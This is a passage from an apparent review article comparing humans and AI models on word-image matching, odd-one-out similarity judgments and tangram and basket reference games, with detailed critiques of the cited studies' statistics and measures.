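Sorting by source can also make a model look best at matching its own pairs. Suppose a model recognises its own words and images but can't tell the other two sources apart. Given three of its own pairs and seven others, and guessing within each group, it would get one match right per group on average, which is 33% of its own pairs and 14% of the rest.

Illion and colleagues suggest instead that the same training shaped both the pairs a model invented and how it matched them. Simple memory is unlikely, because they had switched off the setting that lets the companies train on conversations, and the models sometimes got their own pairs wrong. Their results fit either explanation. None of the significant comparisons they report is between a model's own pairs and the other model's, so the size of any own-model advantage remains unclear.

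The experiment with GPT-4's invented words that Kras describes provides evidence from a single source. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to invent words for the language of a fictional South American tribe, in which a word's sound hints at its meaning. For "movement" it produced "looana". Then 672 Czech and German speakers matched the invented words to their meanings, two at a time. They were right 66% to 73% of the time, depending on their language and the word list, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 scored 75% on one list and 80% on the other, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78% and 82%.

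No player could gain by sorting here, because GPT-4 had made every word. The models still beat people by about ten percentage points, so at least some of the models' advantage on AI-made words probably has nothing to do with sorting. Claude also did at least as well as GPT-4 on GPT-4's own words, which suggests that the two models share associations. (In reference games, too, pairs of models can understand each other better than people understand them.)

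Some of these shared associations may be simple. Marklová and colleagues found that players did better when the longer real word went with the longer invented word, and length was often the strongest cue the researchers measured for the models. GPT-4 matched the Czech word for "again" to "éró" on the grounds that both were short and simple. Matching by length could also help with drawings if long words tend to go with complicated pictures. Illion and colleagues expected properties such as complexity to carry over from words to images, but they did not measure which cues the players used.

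Researchers have studied own-output effects in more detail where models judge text. A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for failing to separate this from bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models from 2024 or earlier chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. But the models favoured their own text over other models' text by only 1.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

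Later results are mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports stronger self-preference when a judge identifies the output as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the effect was no longer significant after controlling for quality and how severely each judge marked.

A preference for its own images can't by itself raise a model's score in the matching game, because every image must be matched to a word. Such a preference could affect the ratings of fit, and each model did rate its own pairs highest. But the overall test of whether ratings depended on the combination of matcher and creator was not quite significant (p = 0.08), and Illion and colleagues say the study was too small to settle the question.

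A better test would need more models. Žatuchin compares the real result with the results from every possible way of assigning a "self" judge to each text. Five models allow 120 assignments, but two models allow only two, so the p-value could never fall below 0.5.

### Fifteen runs of one model

In their statistical tests, Illion and colleagues treat each run of a model like a human participant. But the 25 students have different vocabularies and life histories, while all 15 runs of Gemini come from the same trained network. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, explains that separate runs can be independent draws from one model's range of answers, but they are not independent in the way different people are. Counting them as participants exaggerates the sample size and makes the results look more certain than they are. Fifteen runs give a fairly good estimate of how Gemini 3.0 performs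 on this survey, but a claim about AI in general would rest on a sample of only two models.

Variation between a model's runs doesn't correspond to variation between people. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 but could not analyse six of them, because nearly every run gave the same answer to questions on which people disagree. Runs can also vary in a way that is close to random. In the Italian word game, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs on 16% to 32% of items, depending on the game and the prompt, while three coin flips would all match 25% of the time. Chen and colleagues reduced the three runs to one majority answer for each item, so each model counted only once.

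Marklová and colleagues instead counted every trial as a participant, which gave each model 2,278 "participants" per language. Those trials are all the possible pairs of the same 68 words, so each word appears in 67 of them. If "looana" is an easy word, it can improve the results of 67 "participants".

The choice of unit of analysis can reverse a conclusion. When Žatuchin analyzed the individual trials in the conventional way, allowing only for repeated use of the same items, the models' preference for their own text looked very strong, with a p-value of roughly 0.0001. Treating each combination of writer and judge as the unit gave the p-value of 0.14 from the same data.

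The word-image pairs are also a sample. Vernon pointed out in *A note on the standard error in the contingency matching technique* (1936) that matching experiments have two sources of error, the judges and the material they match. Illion and colleagues describe an analysis that accounts for differences between matchers, but they don't mention accounting for some pairs being easier than others. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which compares people and models on illusions about time, shows one way to handle this. Its 6,684 pairs of scenarios come from only 115 templates, and the analysis treats scenarios from the same template as related.

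The effect sizes that Illion and colleagues print also look wrong. Cohen's *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, so for a comparison with chance it should be

d = (average accuracy − 0.1) / standard deviation

The printed values are much larger than this formula gives. They are closer to 2t/√df, where t is the test statistic and df is the degrees of freedom. The second formula is meant for comparing two separate groups, and it roughly doubles the result when there is only one group.

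| Matcher | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Printed *d* | *d* from average and standard deviation | 2t/√df |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 0.09 | 3 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 7.5 |

The recalculated values are approximate because the paper rounds its averages heavily. The paper also reports 6 degrees of freedom for the test on people, but 25 participants should give 24, and it does not explain the difference. Even the smaller effects are large, but they measure the distance from 10%, which is the wrong baseline for any player who can sort the pairs by source.

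## Picking the odd one out of three objects

Unlike the matching games, the odd-one-out game has no correct answers set in advance. One choice gives little information, but millions of choices are enough to work out which properties people use to judge whether everyday objects are alike.

### The THINGS choices

The largest collection of these choices uses THINGS, a database with photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earned ten cents for every 20 trials, made about 5.5 million choices. The researchers discarded 15% of these because they came from workers who had answered implausibly fast, repeated a pattern of responses or given several different ages. This left 4,699,160 choices by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024).

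The objects can form about 1.06 billion different sets of three, so the choices cover less than half a percent of them. This is enough because similar objects can stand in for one another. If people group a beetle with a bison when the third object is an abacus, they will probably also group an ant with the bison.

Each person made about 380 choices on average, far too few to reconstruct how that person sees the 1,854 objects. The data describe online workers as a group, mostly English speakers. When two workers disagree about a triplet, the data can't show whether they see the objects differently or whether one of them would have chosen differently if asked again a minute later.

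### From choices to an embedding

Zheng and colleagues introduced the method that most of these studies use to turn choices into an embedding. It gives each object a list of weights, one for each dimension, and no weight can be negative. A weight describes how much of some property the object has, such as being food or being red. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists:

similarity(A, B) = (A's weight × B's weight on dimension 1) + (the same for dimension 2) + ...

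A softmax then turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities:

P(A and B go together) = exp(similarity of A and B) / (sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs)

Here is an example with invented weights on four dimensions.

| Object | Food | Drink | Red | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

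Tomato and milk overlap only on food, so their similarity is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. The table overlaps with neither, so the other two similarities are 0. The probability that a player picks the table as the odd one out is exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + 1 + 1) = 4.48 / 6.48, or 69%.

If wine replaces the table, the numbers look like this:

| Pair | Similarity | exp(similarity) | Probability | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
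| Milk and wine | 2.75 | 15.6 | 60% | Tomato |
| Tomato and wine | 1.75 | 5.8 | 22% | Milk |
| Tomato and milk | 1.5 | 4.5 | 17% | Wine |

Tomato and milk are as similar as before, but the probability of grouping them has dropped from 69% to 17% because another pair is more similar. The model handles context this way without changing any weights.

Now suppose a player ignores colour. Deleting the red column lowers the similarity of tomato and wine to 0.75 and raises the probability of dropping the tomato from 60% to 70%, so the tomato is still the most likely choice. Two players can therefore give the same answer to a triplet even though one uses a property that the other ignores.

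A program learns the weights from the recorded choices. It starts with random weights on 90 or 100 dimensions and repeatedly adjusts them to make those choices more probable. A penalty on large weights pushes unnecessary ones to zero, and the researchers delete dimensions where almost all the weights are near zero. They then name each remaining dimension, for example "animal-related" or "red", after looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

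Zheng and colleagues derived 49 dimensions from 1.45 million choices, and later researchers derived 66 from 4.7 million. The number depends on the amount of data and the method, so it is not a count of the properties people know about. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reduces the published human embedding for a set of 128 concepts to 30 dimensions while keeping 95% of the variation.

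The human embedding predicts behaviour outside the choices used to build it, so those choices evidently reflect something people use in other tasks too. Zheng and colleagues chose 48 objects and refitted the model without any triplet containing two or more of them. Its predicted similarities for those objects correlated at 0.90 with similarities measured from new choices. The full embedding also placed objects in the correct one of 23 categories 85% of the time, and it partly predicted how typical people think an object is of its category (a median correlation of 0.55).

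### Giving ChatGPT and Gemini the same triplets

Du and colleagues gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. ChatGPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received each object's name and a short definition of it. Gemini received the three photographs side by side. Both models are now several generations old.

The team fitted an embedding to each model's choices with the method of Zheng and colleagues. They kept each model's top 66 dimensions to match the human embedding, so the equal number is not a finding. Most dimensions were easy to name. Both models had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics, as people do.

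The models tended to divide these areas more finely. ChatGPT had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. Explaining ChatGPT's choices also took fewer dimensions per object than explaining people's. Keeping only the three to eight largest weights of each object preserved 95% to 99% of the embedding's ability to explain ChatGPT's choices. The same level required two to ten weights for Gemini and seven to thirteen for people.

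The clearest gap was in colour. The human embedding had dimensions for white, red, black, green, yellow, orange and the colour of sand. ChatGPT had none of these, which is unsurprising because it received only names and definitions. Gemini could see the photographs, but it had only a general "colourful" dimension and one that mixed green with plants. It also had several dimensions for shape and texture, so it did use visual information.

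The missing dimension for red shows that redness had too little effect on Gemini's choices for the method to detect, though Gemini may still have been able to see red. Du and colleagues suggest that prompts drawing attention to a property such as "red" could bring the models' choices closer to people's. If so, part of the difference is in which properties a model uses when the prompt doesn't specify any.

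### What "85.9% of the noise ceiling" measures

Du and colleagues call the embeddings "stable" and "predictive" in their abstract and report in their discussion that the multimodal model, Gemini, predicted individual choices at 85.9% of the noise ceiling. That figure compares Gemini with itself, so it does not show how well Gemini predicts human choices.

Du and colleagues fitted an embedding to most of Gemini's choices, then used it to predict the rest with 63.4% accuracy. To estimate the ceiling on this accuracy, they gave Gemini 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each and measured how consistently it answered. The ceiling was 73.8%, so the embedding reached 85.9% of it (63.4 / 73.8), a figure calculated without any human choices.

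| Whose choices | Accuracy of the embedding fitted to them | Noise ceiling | Accuracy divided by ceiling | Share of the distance from chance to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87.1% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 85.9% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95.4% | 91% |

A model that grouped objects only by size could score very well on this measure and still choose a different odd one out than people do in most triplets. The measure shows that Gemini's choices follow a pattern that 66 dimensions can largely capture, and the comparison with people has to start from that pattern.

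Dividing by the ceiling also makes the result look better than it is, because random guesses would reach 45% of Gemini's ceiling. The last column of the table corrects for this by measuring from the chance level of 33.3%. On that scale, the embeddings capture about three quarters of what is predictable in the models' choices and about nine tenths in people's.

Du and colleagues compared models with people directly by correlating the similarities derived from their choices among the 48 objects. Among openly available models, for example, the correlation with people was 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which reads only text, and 0.70 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, which sees images. Both are well below the 0.90 that the human embedding achieved in predicting people's similarities for the same objects.

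### Counting the shared dimensions

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions themselves by correlating the weights that each pair of dimensions gives to the 1,854 objects. They found that 31 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that people and both models share 38 dimensions.

The count of 38 ChatGPT dimensions that match both a human one and one of Gemini's uses a cut-off of 0.2, while the count of 31 that match a human one uses 0.4. This is why the first count is larger, even though it requires an additional match. At 0.4, it could not exceed 31 and would probably be lower.

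The cut-off matters a lot because the share of variation that two dimensions have in common is the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.4 means they share 16%, and 0.2 means only 4%. With 1,854 objects, a correlation of 0.2 is very unlikely to arise by chance, but two dimensions can reach it while ranking most objects quite differently.

Counting the model dimensions that match human ones at 0.8 or higher would be much more informative than counting those that match at 0.2, because 0.8 is roughly how well dimensions match when the underlying choices are identical. When Zheng and colleagues fitted their model to the same human choices several times, about 39 of the 47 to 50 dimensions in one version matched a dimension in another at 0.8 or higher. A curve showing the count at every cut-off would be better still.

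Even when their dimensions are similar enough to match above 0.4, Gemini and people can divide the objects differently. Gemini has an insect dimension that overlaps with two human dimensions, one for animals and one for disgusting or slimy things. People have one dimension for drinks and other fluids, which Gemini splits into fluids and containers.

### The comparison with brain scans

Du and colleagues also tested the embeddings on brain scans of four people looking at thousands of photographs of natural scenes. One analysis checked whether photographs with similar weights produced similar activity in each small patch of the brain. ChatGPT's embedding did about 60% as well as the human one, and Gemini's did about 85% as well. Another analysis used the weights to predict the activity at each point in the brain. ChatGPT's embedding did about 90% as well as the human one, and Gemini's did nearly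 as well as the human one.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The scenes were not THINGS photographs, so the team had to estimate their weights. For all three embeddings, they did this using features from CLIP, the image-and-caption model from the bouba-kiki experiments. The prediction method could then reweight the 66 estimates freely. Three sets of estimates calculated from the same features would tend to do about equally well, even if the original embeddings differed. CLIP does not explain the whole result, though, because the human and Gemini embeddings did better than CLIP itself in brain areas that respond to scenes, bodies and faces.

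### Why vision networks seem to give the opposite result

An earlier study led by Florian Mahner, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), applied the same kind of analysis to vision networks and reached a less favourable conclusion. Its main example was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. VGG-16's similarities between objects correlated with people's at 0.55, but its dimensions were mostly visual, while people relied more on meaning. The network sometimes chose the same object as people for a different reason, as the colour-blind player did with the tomato.

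Du and colleagues found models that neglect colour and favour meaning, while Mahner's team found networks that favour appearance. The main reason is probably that they studied different kinds of model. VGG-16 learned only from labelled photographs, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini learned from enormous amounts of text. When Du and colleagues applied their method to SimCLR, a network trained only on images, they found hardly any dimensions based on meaning, which agrees with Mahner's result.

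The studies also obtained the models' choices in different ways. VGG-16 can't answer a question, so the team used its internal activations to find the two most similar images and counted the third as the odd one out. Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini in words. The method makes a large difference even within one model. Qwen2-VL's similarities had a correlation of 0.70 with people's when they asked it to choose, but 0.42 when they calculated its choices from its image features. Those features come only from the part of the model that processes images, so the lower correlation doesn't reflect what the language part adds.

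Asking models in words doesn't always help. Athreya and Malladi included THINGS triplets among their four tasks and showed the models numbered photographs. The seven open multimodal models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. None of them did better than always picking the same position would, although they contain vision networks that can sort objects quite well. Ten of the 23 commercial models agreed with people more often than the best vision network did. The smallest of these ten was GPT-5 Nano.

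Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, show that vision networks capture more meaning than the VGG-16 result might suggest. For each of 162 vision models, they calculated the similarities among 22,248 THINGS photographs, reduced them to 50 non-negative dimensions, and scored every dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. Online volunteers then looked at the top 64 images for each dimension in a sample and said whether the images shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither.

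Of the dimensions that most models shared, the volunteers labelled 80% as conceptual or as both conceptual and visual. They could find no pattern in 78% of the dimensions unique to one model. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better.

This doesn't mean that a typical vision network organises objects as people do. The peculiar dimensions contributed about as much to each model's similarities as the shared ones. A network can have a good dimension for animals and still pair a lizard with a plant, because other dimensions pull the choice towards texture or something nobody can name.

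### Comparing two pairs

Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, use a related game in which the player sees two pairs and decides which pair is more similar. A pair may contain two words, two images or one of each. Random guessing would score 50%. The benchmark's first release has 2,875 choices by 115 people. The multimodal models that Li and colleagues tested were four versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, a similar model from Google. As with CLIP's bouba-kiki results, these models' scores don't apply to chatbots.

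| Comparison | Agreement of multimodal models with people | Different comparisons | Human choices per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two images in each pair | 58.5% to 63.5% | 100 | About 10 |
| An image and a word | 51.5% to 56.1% | 672 | About 1.4 |
| Two words in each pair | Lowest for every model, sometimes below 50% | 100 | About 9 |

The image-text scores are barely above chance, and Li and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends on the type of comparison. But the last column suggests another reason for the gap between images and mixed pairs. Li and colleagues scored the models against the majority choice, which came from about ten people for two images but was usually one person's answer for an image and a word.

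Individual answers in this game vary a lot, which makes them hard to predict. When exactly two people had judged a comparison, they agreed only 52.8% of the time (kappa = 0.056). Almost all of those comparisons must be image-text ones, because the other types have many more human choices per comparison. At that rate of agreement, even a perfect predictor of the more popular answer would match an individual's choice at most about 62% of the time. This estimate is rough because it rests on 161 comparisons, but scores of 51.5% to 56.1% look less poor against a ceiling of 62% than against 100%.

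Noise can't explain the poor results on words, because each of those comparisons had about nine human choices and models trained only on text reached 57% to 69%. Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to match pictures with captions leaves less capacity for fine distinctions between words. Since the benchmark is supposed to grow, the obvious improvement is to collect many more human choices for each image-text comparison before adding new comparisons.

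### Training models on human choices

If models organise objects differently from people, researchers can try to change that by training them on the THINGS choices. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger image classifiers were more accurate but not consistently closer to human similarity judgments. Fitting a simple linear transformation of a network's embeddings to the human choices did bring it closer. The improvement carried over to THINGS photographs held back from the fitting, and to two other sets of human judgments, made by arranging objects on a screen.

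*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* develops this into a method called AligNet. The team fitted a linear transformation to a version of SigLIP so that the model's probabilities for each triplet came close to those estimated for people. This raised its agreement with human choices on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of 66.7%. The transformed model then labelled a very large number of new triplets from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the team trained other vision models to reproduce its answers.

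Some of the improvement might come from copying any good teacher model, so the team also trained the same models on the original SigLIP's answers, without the human data.

| Model | Before training | After copying the original teacher | After copying the human-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (trained on labelled images) | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2 (trained on images without labels) | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
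| SigLIP (trained on images and captions) | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

For ViT-B, about half of the gain came from copying a better model and the other half from the human choices. For DINOv2, copying the original teacher slightly lowered agreement, so the whole gain came from the human choices.

A high score on THINGS is unsurprising for a model that has learned from THINGS, so new tests matter more. The team collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people. Each triplet had three images from different categories, three from the same category, or two from one category and one from another. The team also tested two of Google's chatbots on these triplets.

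| Images in the triplet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Models after AligNet training | One person against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 55.0% | 61.3% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| One category | 58.8% | 61.3% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 89.9% | 93.1% to 94.2% | 89.2% |

*When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), an announcement by the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, mentions an improvement of up to 93.5% on the broadest judgments. This is a relative increase, as the score of the model, ViT-L, rose from 35.5%, just above guessing, to 68.6%.

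The announcement also says that some models surpass the reliability of human ratings. This is true for two kinds of triplet, but the comparison favours the models because the team scored each model against the majority choice and each person against the other four. If four of five people pick the same image, a model that also picks it scores 100%, while the people average 80%.

The chatbots' results in the same column are better than the paper suggests when it describes them as especially weak on images from three different categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority 61.3% of the time, about as often as one person agreed with the others, and the paper doesn't mention any training on THINGS for this model. The chatbots do score lower than the AligNet models on these images.

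Some of the best evidence for AligNet comes from measurements not used in training. People take longer over triplets they find hard. Before training, the models' uncertainty about triplets of objects from three different categories was almost unrelated to people's response times. Afterwards, the correlation was between about 0.4 and 0.5. The trained models were also better at classifying new images from a single labelled example in 32 of 40 tests. Before training, ViT-B placed pictures of lizards close to some plants and fruit because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After training, it placed them closer to other animals.

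On separate ratings of how similar two images from the same category are, AligNet helped with animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The team suspects that THINGS contains too few objects of those last three kinds. If so, the models learned more about how people group the objects in THINGS than about how people compare objects of the same kind, such as two chairs.

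## Describing ambiguous figures to a partner

People do odd-one-out tasks alone, so their choices show how they group things but not whether anyone else could follow the grouping. Reference games test that, because a pair succeeds only if the matcher can see the picture the way the director describes it.

### How people settle on a description

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran the version of this task that most later studies copy. They seated two students with an opaque screen between them and gave each the same 12 figures on cards. The director's cards lay in a set order, and the pair talked until the matcher had arranged the matcher's own cards in the same order. Eight pairs did this six times each, with the same figures in a new order each time.

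The figures were tangrams, silhouettes built from seven simple geometric shapes. A tangram has no name and might look like a dancer, a skater or a diamond on top of two triangles, so the pair has to find a description that works for both of them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) quote a director who began with "someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs" and then explained where the two feet were. If the target were a flamingo, both players would already know the word, and the game would mostly test vocabulary.

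In the 1986 study, one director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round this had become "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and only 2% of the placements were wrong. Matchers helped by asking questions, or by repeating part of a description doubtfully until the director added more. Practice alone doesn't explain the shortening, because Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier finding that people shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply.

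In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) repeated the experiment online with 83 pairs. The partners typed their messages and learned after each one whether the matcher had chosen correctly. Descriptions became more stable within each pair but increasingly different between pairs. Several pairs came to call the same figure "ghost" or "angel", while others settled on a description nobody else used. Words that the director had used for only one figure in the first round were the most likely to remain in the last. Directors also shortened a description more if the matcher had chosen correctly the last time they used it.

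Researchers look for three signs that partners have formed a convention: accuracy rises, descriptions get shorter and the wording stabilises. Any name, such as "ghost" or "angel", is equally good if the matcher finds the figure, so researchers score accuracy only by whether the matcher picks the target.

Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested whether a convention is an arbitrary tag, like a person's name, or reflects how the partners see the figure. In each of 151 pairs, both people privately described 20 tangrams, played a reference game together with 10 similar ones, and then described the first 20 again. Partners' descriptions of those 20 became more alike, even though they had never discussed them. People also reused wording from the game more often for figures that looked more like the ones they had discussed.

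The increase was small, and some of it may come from talking about tangrams at all. Figures that pairs discussed repeatedly seemed to produce more convergence than figures they discussed once, but Ji and colleagues put the probability of that difference at 94%, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Even so, a concept, unlike a label for a single figure, can be extended to new cases, and most experiments with AI partners don't test for this.

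### GPT-5 with people and with a copy of itself

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model in late 2025. Each pair played 50 turns with 10 tangrams, so every figure was the target five times. The players swapped roles each turn, and after each turn both saw the target and the matcher's choice. Nobody told the human players whether their partner was a person. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning effort, which limits how much it reasons before answering.

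The chance level was 10%. The table gives results for the first and last blocks of ten turns.

| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Word overlap with the figure's previous description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, and about twice the human value at the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

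Human pairs showed all three signs of a convention, becoming more accurate, reusing more of their wording and shortening their descriptions. The AI pairs also became more accurate and reused more of their wording, but they barely shortened their descriptions. The mixed pairs improved a little on every measure, but finished less accurate than the human pairs had been at the start.

The overlap scores make people look less consistent than they were. Jones and colleagues calculated overlap like this:

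overlap = number of words in both descriptions / number of different words in the two descriptions together

Suppose a director says "leaping dancer, diamond head" in one block and "leaping dancer" in the next. Two of the four words appear in both, so the overlap is 0.5, although the director only dropped a detail. Repeating all four words would score 1. The measure therefore gives people lower scores for shortening their descriptions and GPT-5 higher scores for repeating long ones.

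Humans and AI models also described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to sort the descriptions into analogies ("the ice skater"), geometric descriptions (triangles and diamonds) and mixtures of the two.

| Pair | Analogy | Geometric | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 12% | 13% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 24% | 23% | 52% |

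Counting the mixed descriptions, 62% of the AI pairs' descriptions contained an analogy, such as to a person or an animal, compared with 81% of the human pairs'. GPT-5 seldom relied on the analogy alone (5% of descriptions), whereas people usually did.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. The mixed pairs' messages were then about as long as those of human pairs, with a similar balance of analogy and geometry. The new prompt also made GPT-5 much harder to recognise as an AI. Yet accuracy improved only slightly over the original prompt (p = 0.04) and stayed far below that of human pairs, which suggests that style was not the main problem. Two copies of GPT-5 with this prompt were concise and highly accurate. The conciseness was expected, because the team had used games between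 copies to adjust the prompt, but the accuracy shows that GPT-5 can use short descriptions when its partner is another GPT-5.

Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need compatible ways of interpreting the figures before they can build a convention, and that two copies of one model have them from the start. Similarly, in the matching game with invented words, models did best on their own word-image pairs.

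Part of the problem may be that GPT-5 was bad at perceiving tangrams. Two copies of GPT-5 share every bias that training could give them, yet they scored only 56% in the first block. Poor perception would also lower the first scores of mixed pairs, but it can't explain why, with the same feedback, the AI pairs then climbed to 99% while the mixed pairs got stuck at about 70%.

### Recognising the words instead of the figure

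The AI pairs had an advantage that didn't depend on seeing the figures in the same way. After the first block, the record of the game contained a description of every figure and the right answer for each. If the director then repeated most of a 57-word description, the matcher could find the earlier version and choose the same figure again.

In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) show how much models can gain from earlier descriptions. They gave four openly available models transcripts of games people had played with 12 tangrams and had the models act as the matcher. Random guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time.

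| Earlier turns the model could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Slightly above chance |
| Turns from other pairs or groups | 30% to 50% |
| Turns from the same game | Up to about 80% |

Accuracy was also low when the models read the same game with every earlier description of the target removed, so the models needed to have seen those same people describe that figure. Human readers who had not taken part in the games did much better than the models at the beginning, when there was little or no history to use.

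Tan and colleagues then removed the pictures. All four models started near chance, which shows that they had been getting some information from the images. Most did worse than they had with pictures, but Llama 3.2 did better in most conditions, so it must have been relying mainly on the text.

The AI pairs' accuracy rose from 56% in the first block to 86% in the second. Jones and colleagues argue that the low initial accuracy is a sign of real conventions, because it shows that the copies did not understand each other from the outset. But searching the transcript would also produce low accuracy in the first block, when there is nothing to search, and a sudden rise in the second. Mixed pairs would gain less from searching because their wording changed more.

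People remember earlier wording too, so an AI pair that relies on it may still have formed a convention. A better test would be to give AI pairs the task that Ji and colleagues gave people, and see whether descriptions carry over to similar figures the pair has never discussed.

### Separating the director from the matcher

Players swapped roles in the GPT-5 study, so the overall accuracy of the mixed pairs reflects both how well GPT-5 describes figures to people and how well it follows their descriptions. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the roles fixed in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, so their results separate the two.

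The experiment used photographs of 12 baskets in place of tangrams. The matcher's display included a few extra baskets so that the last choices weren't obvious. The players could chat freely while the matcher put the baskets in order, as in the 1986 game. Each pair played four rounds. The AI player was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off to keep the conversation fast.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | First-round accuracy | Average change per round |
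|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

The human pairs behaved as expected. One pair considered several descriptions of a basket before settling on "scary rodent". The pairs' wording was also fairly stable. More than half of the content words in a typical description came from the previous round, a measure that doesn't penalise shortening.

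In the first round, people understood GPT-5.2's descriptions about as well as they understood other people's. Incompatible ways of seeing are therefore unlikely to fully explain the failure of mixed pairs, at least with baskets. Later, the AI director used new words for baskets it had already described successfully. It also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. In one game, the target was a rounded basket with a dark handle, but GPT-5.2 described one shaped like a cat's head, so the matcher could not identify the target from the description.

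In the opposite arrangement, with a person directing GPT-5.2, accuracy was low from the start, and these pairs needed more words and turns than any others. GPT-5.2 kept asking for unnecessary confirmation. When one director described a rabbit-shaped basket as the front-facing one with red eyes, GPT-5.2 asked whether it had little feet. The director added the feet to the description in later rounds, but GPT-5.2 still mentioned the red eyes again in its final reply.

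### Why AI pairs improved in one study and declined in the other

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no ability to build common ground, even with a copy of itself. Jones and colleagues, however, found that copies of GPT-5 did form conventions. Both results could be right, because the experiments differ in so many ways.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets, plus extras for the matcher |
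| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, no reasoning |
| Roles | Swapped every turn | Fixed |
| Next target | Highlighted on the screen | Director follows a sequence of 12 |
| Feedback | After every description | After a whole round at the earliest |
| Accuracy of AI pairs | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |

The starting points differ because the pictures differ. A basket has a lid, a handle and a colour, so a long literal description is often enough to identify it. Pairs that begin at 92% can gain at most eight points, so their failure to improve is weak evidence that they can't form conventions, but this limit doesn't explain why they got worse.

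Losing track of the sequence is probably part of the explanation. An AI pair could understand every description and still lose points because the director described the ninth basket when it should have described the third. This couldn't happen in the tangram game, which highlighted one target at a time.

Reasoning effort may also matter. Zeng and colleagues repeated the AI games at three higher effort settings, with no more than two runs of each.

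| GPT-5.2's reasoning effort | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
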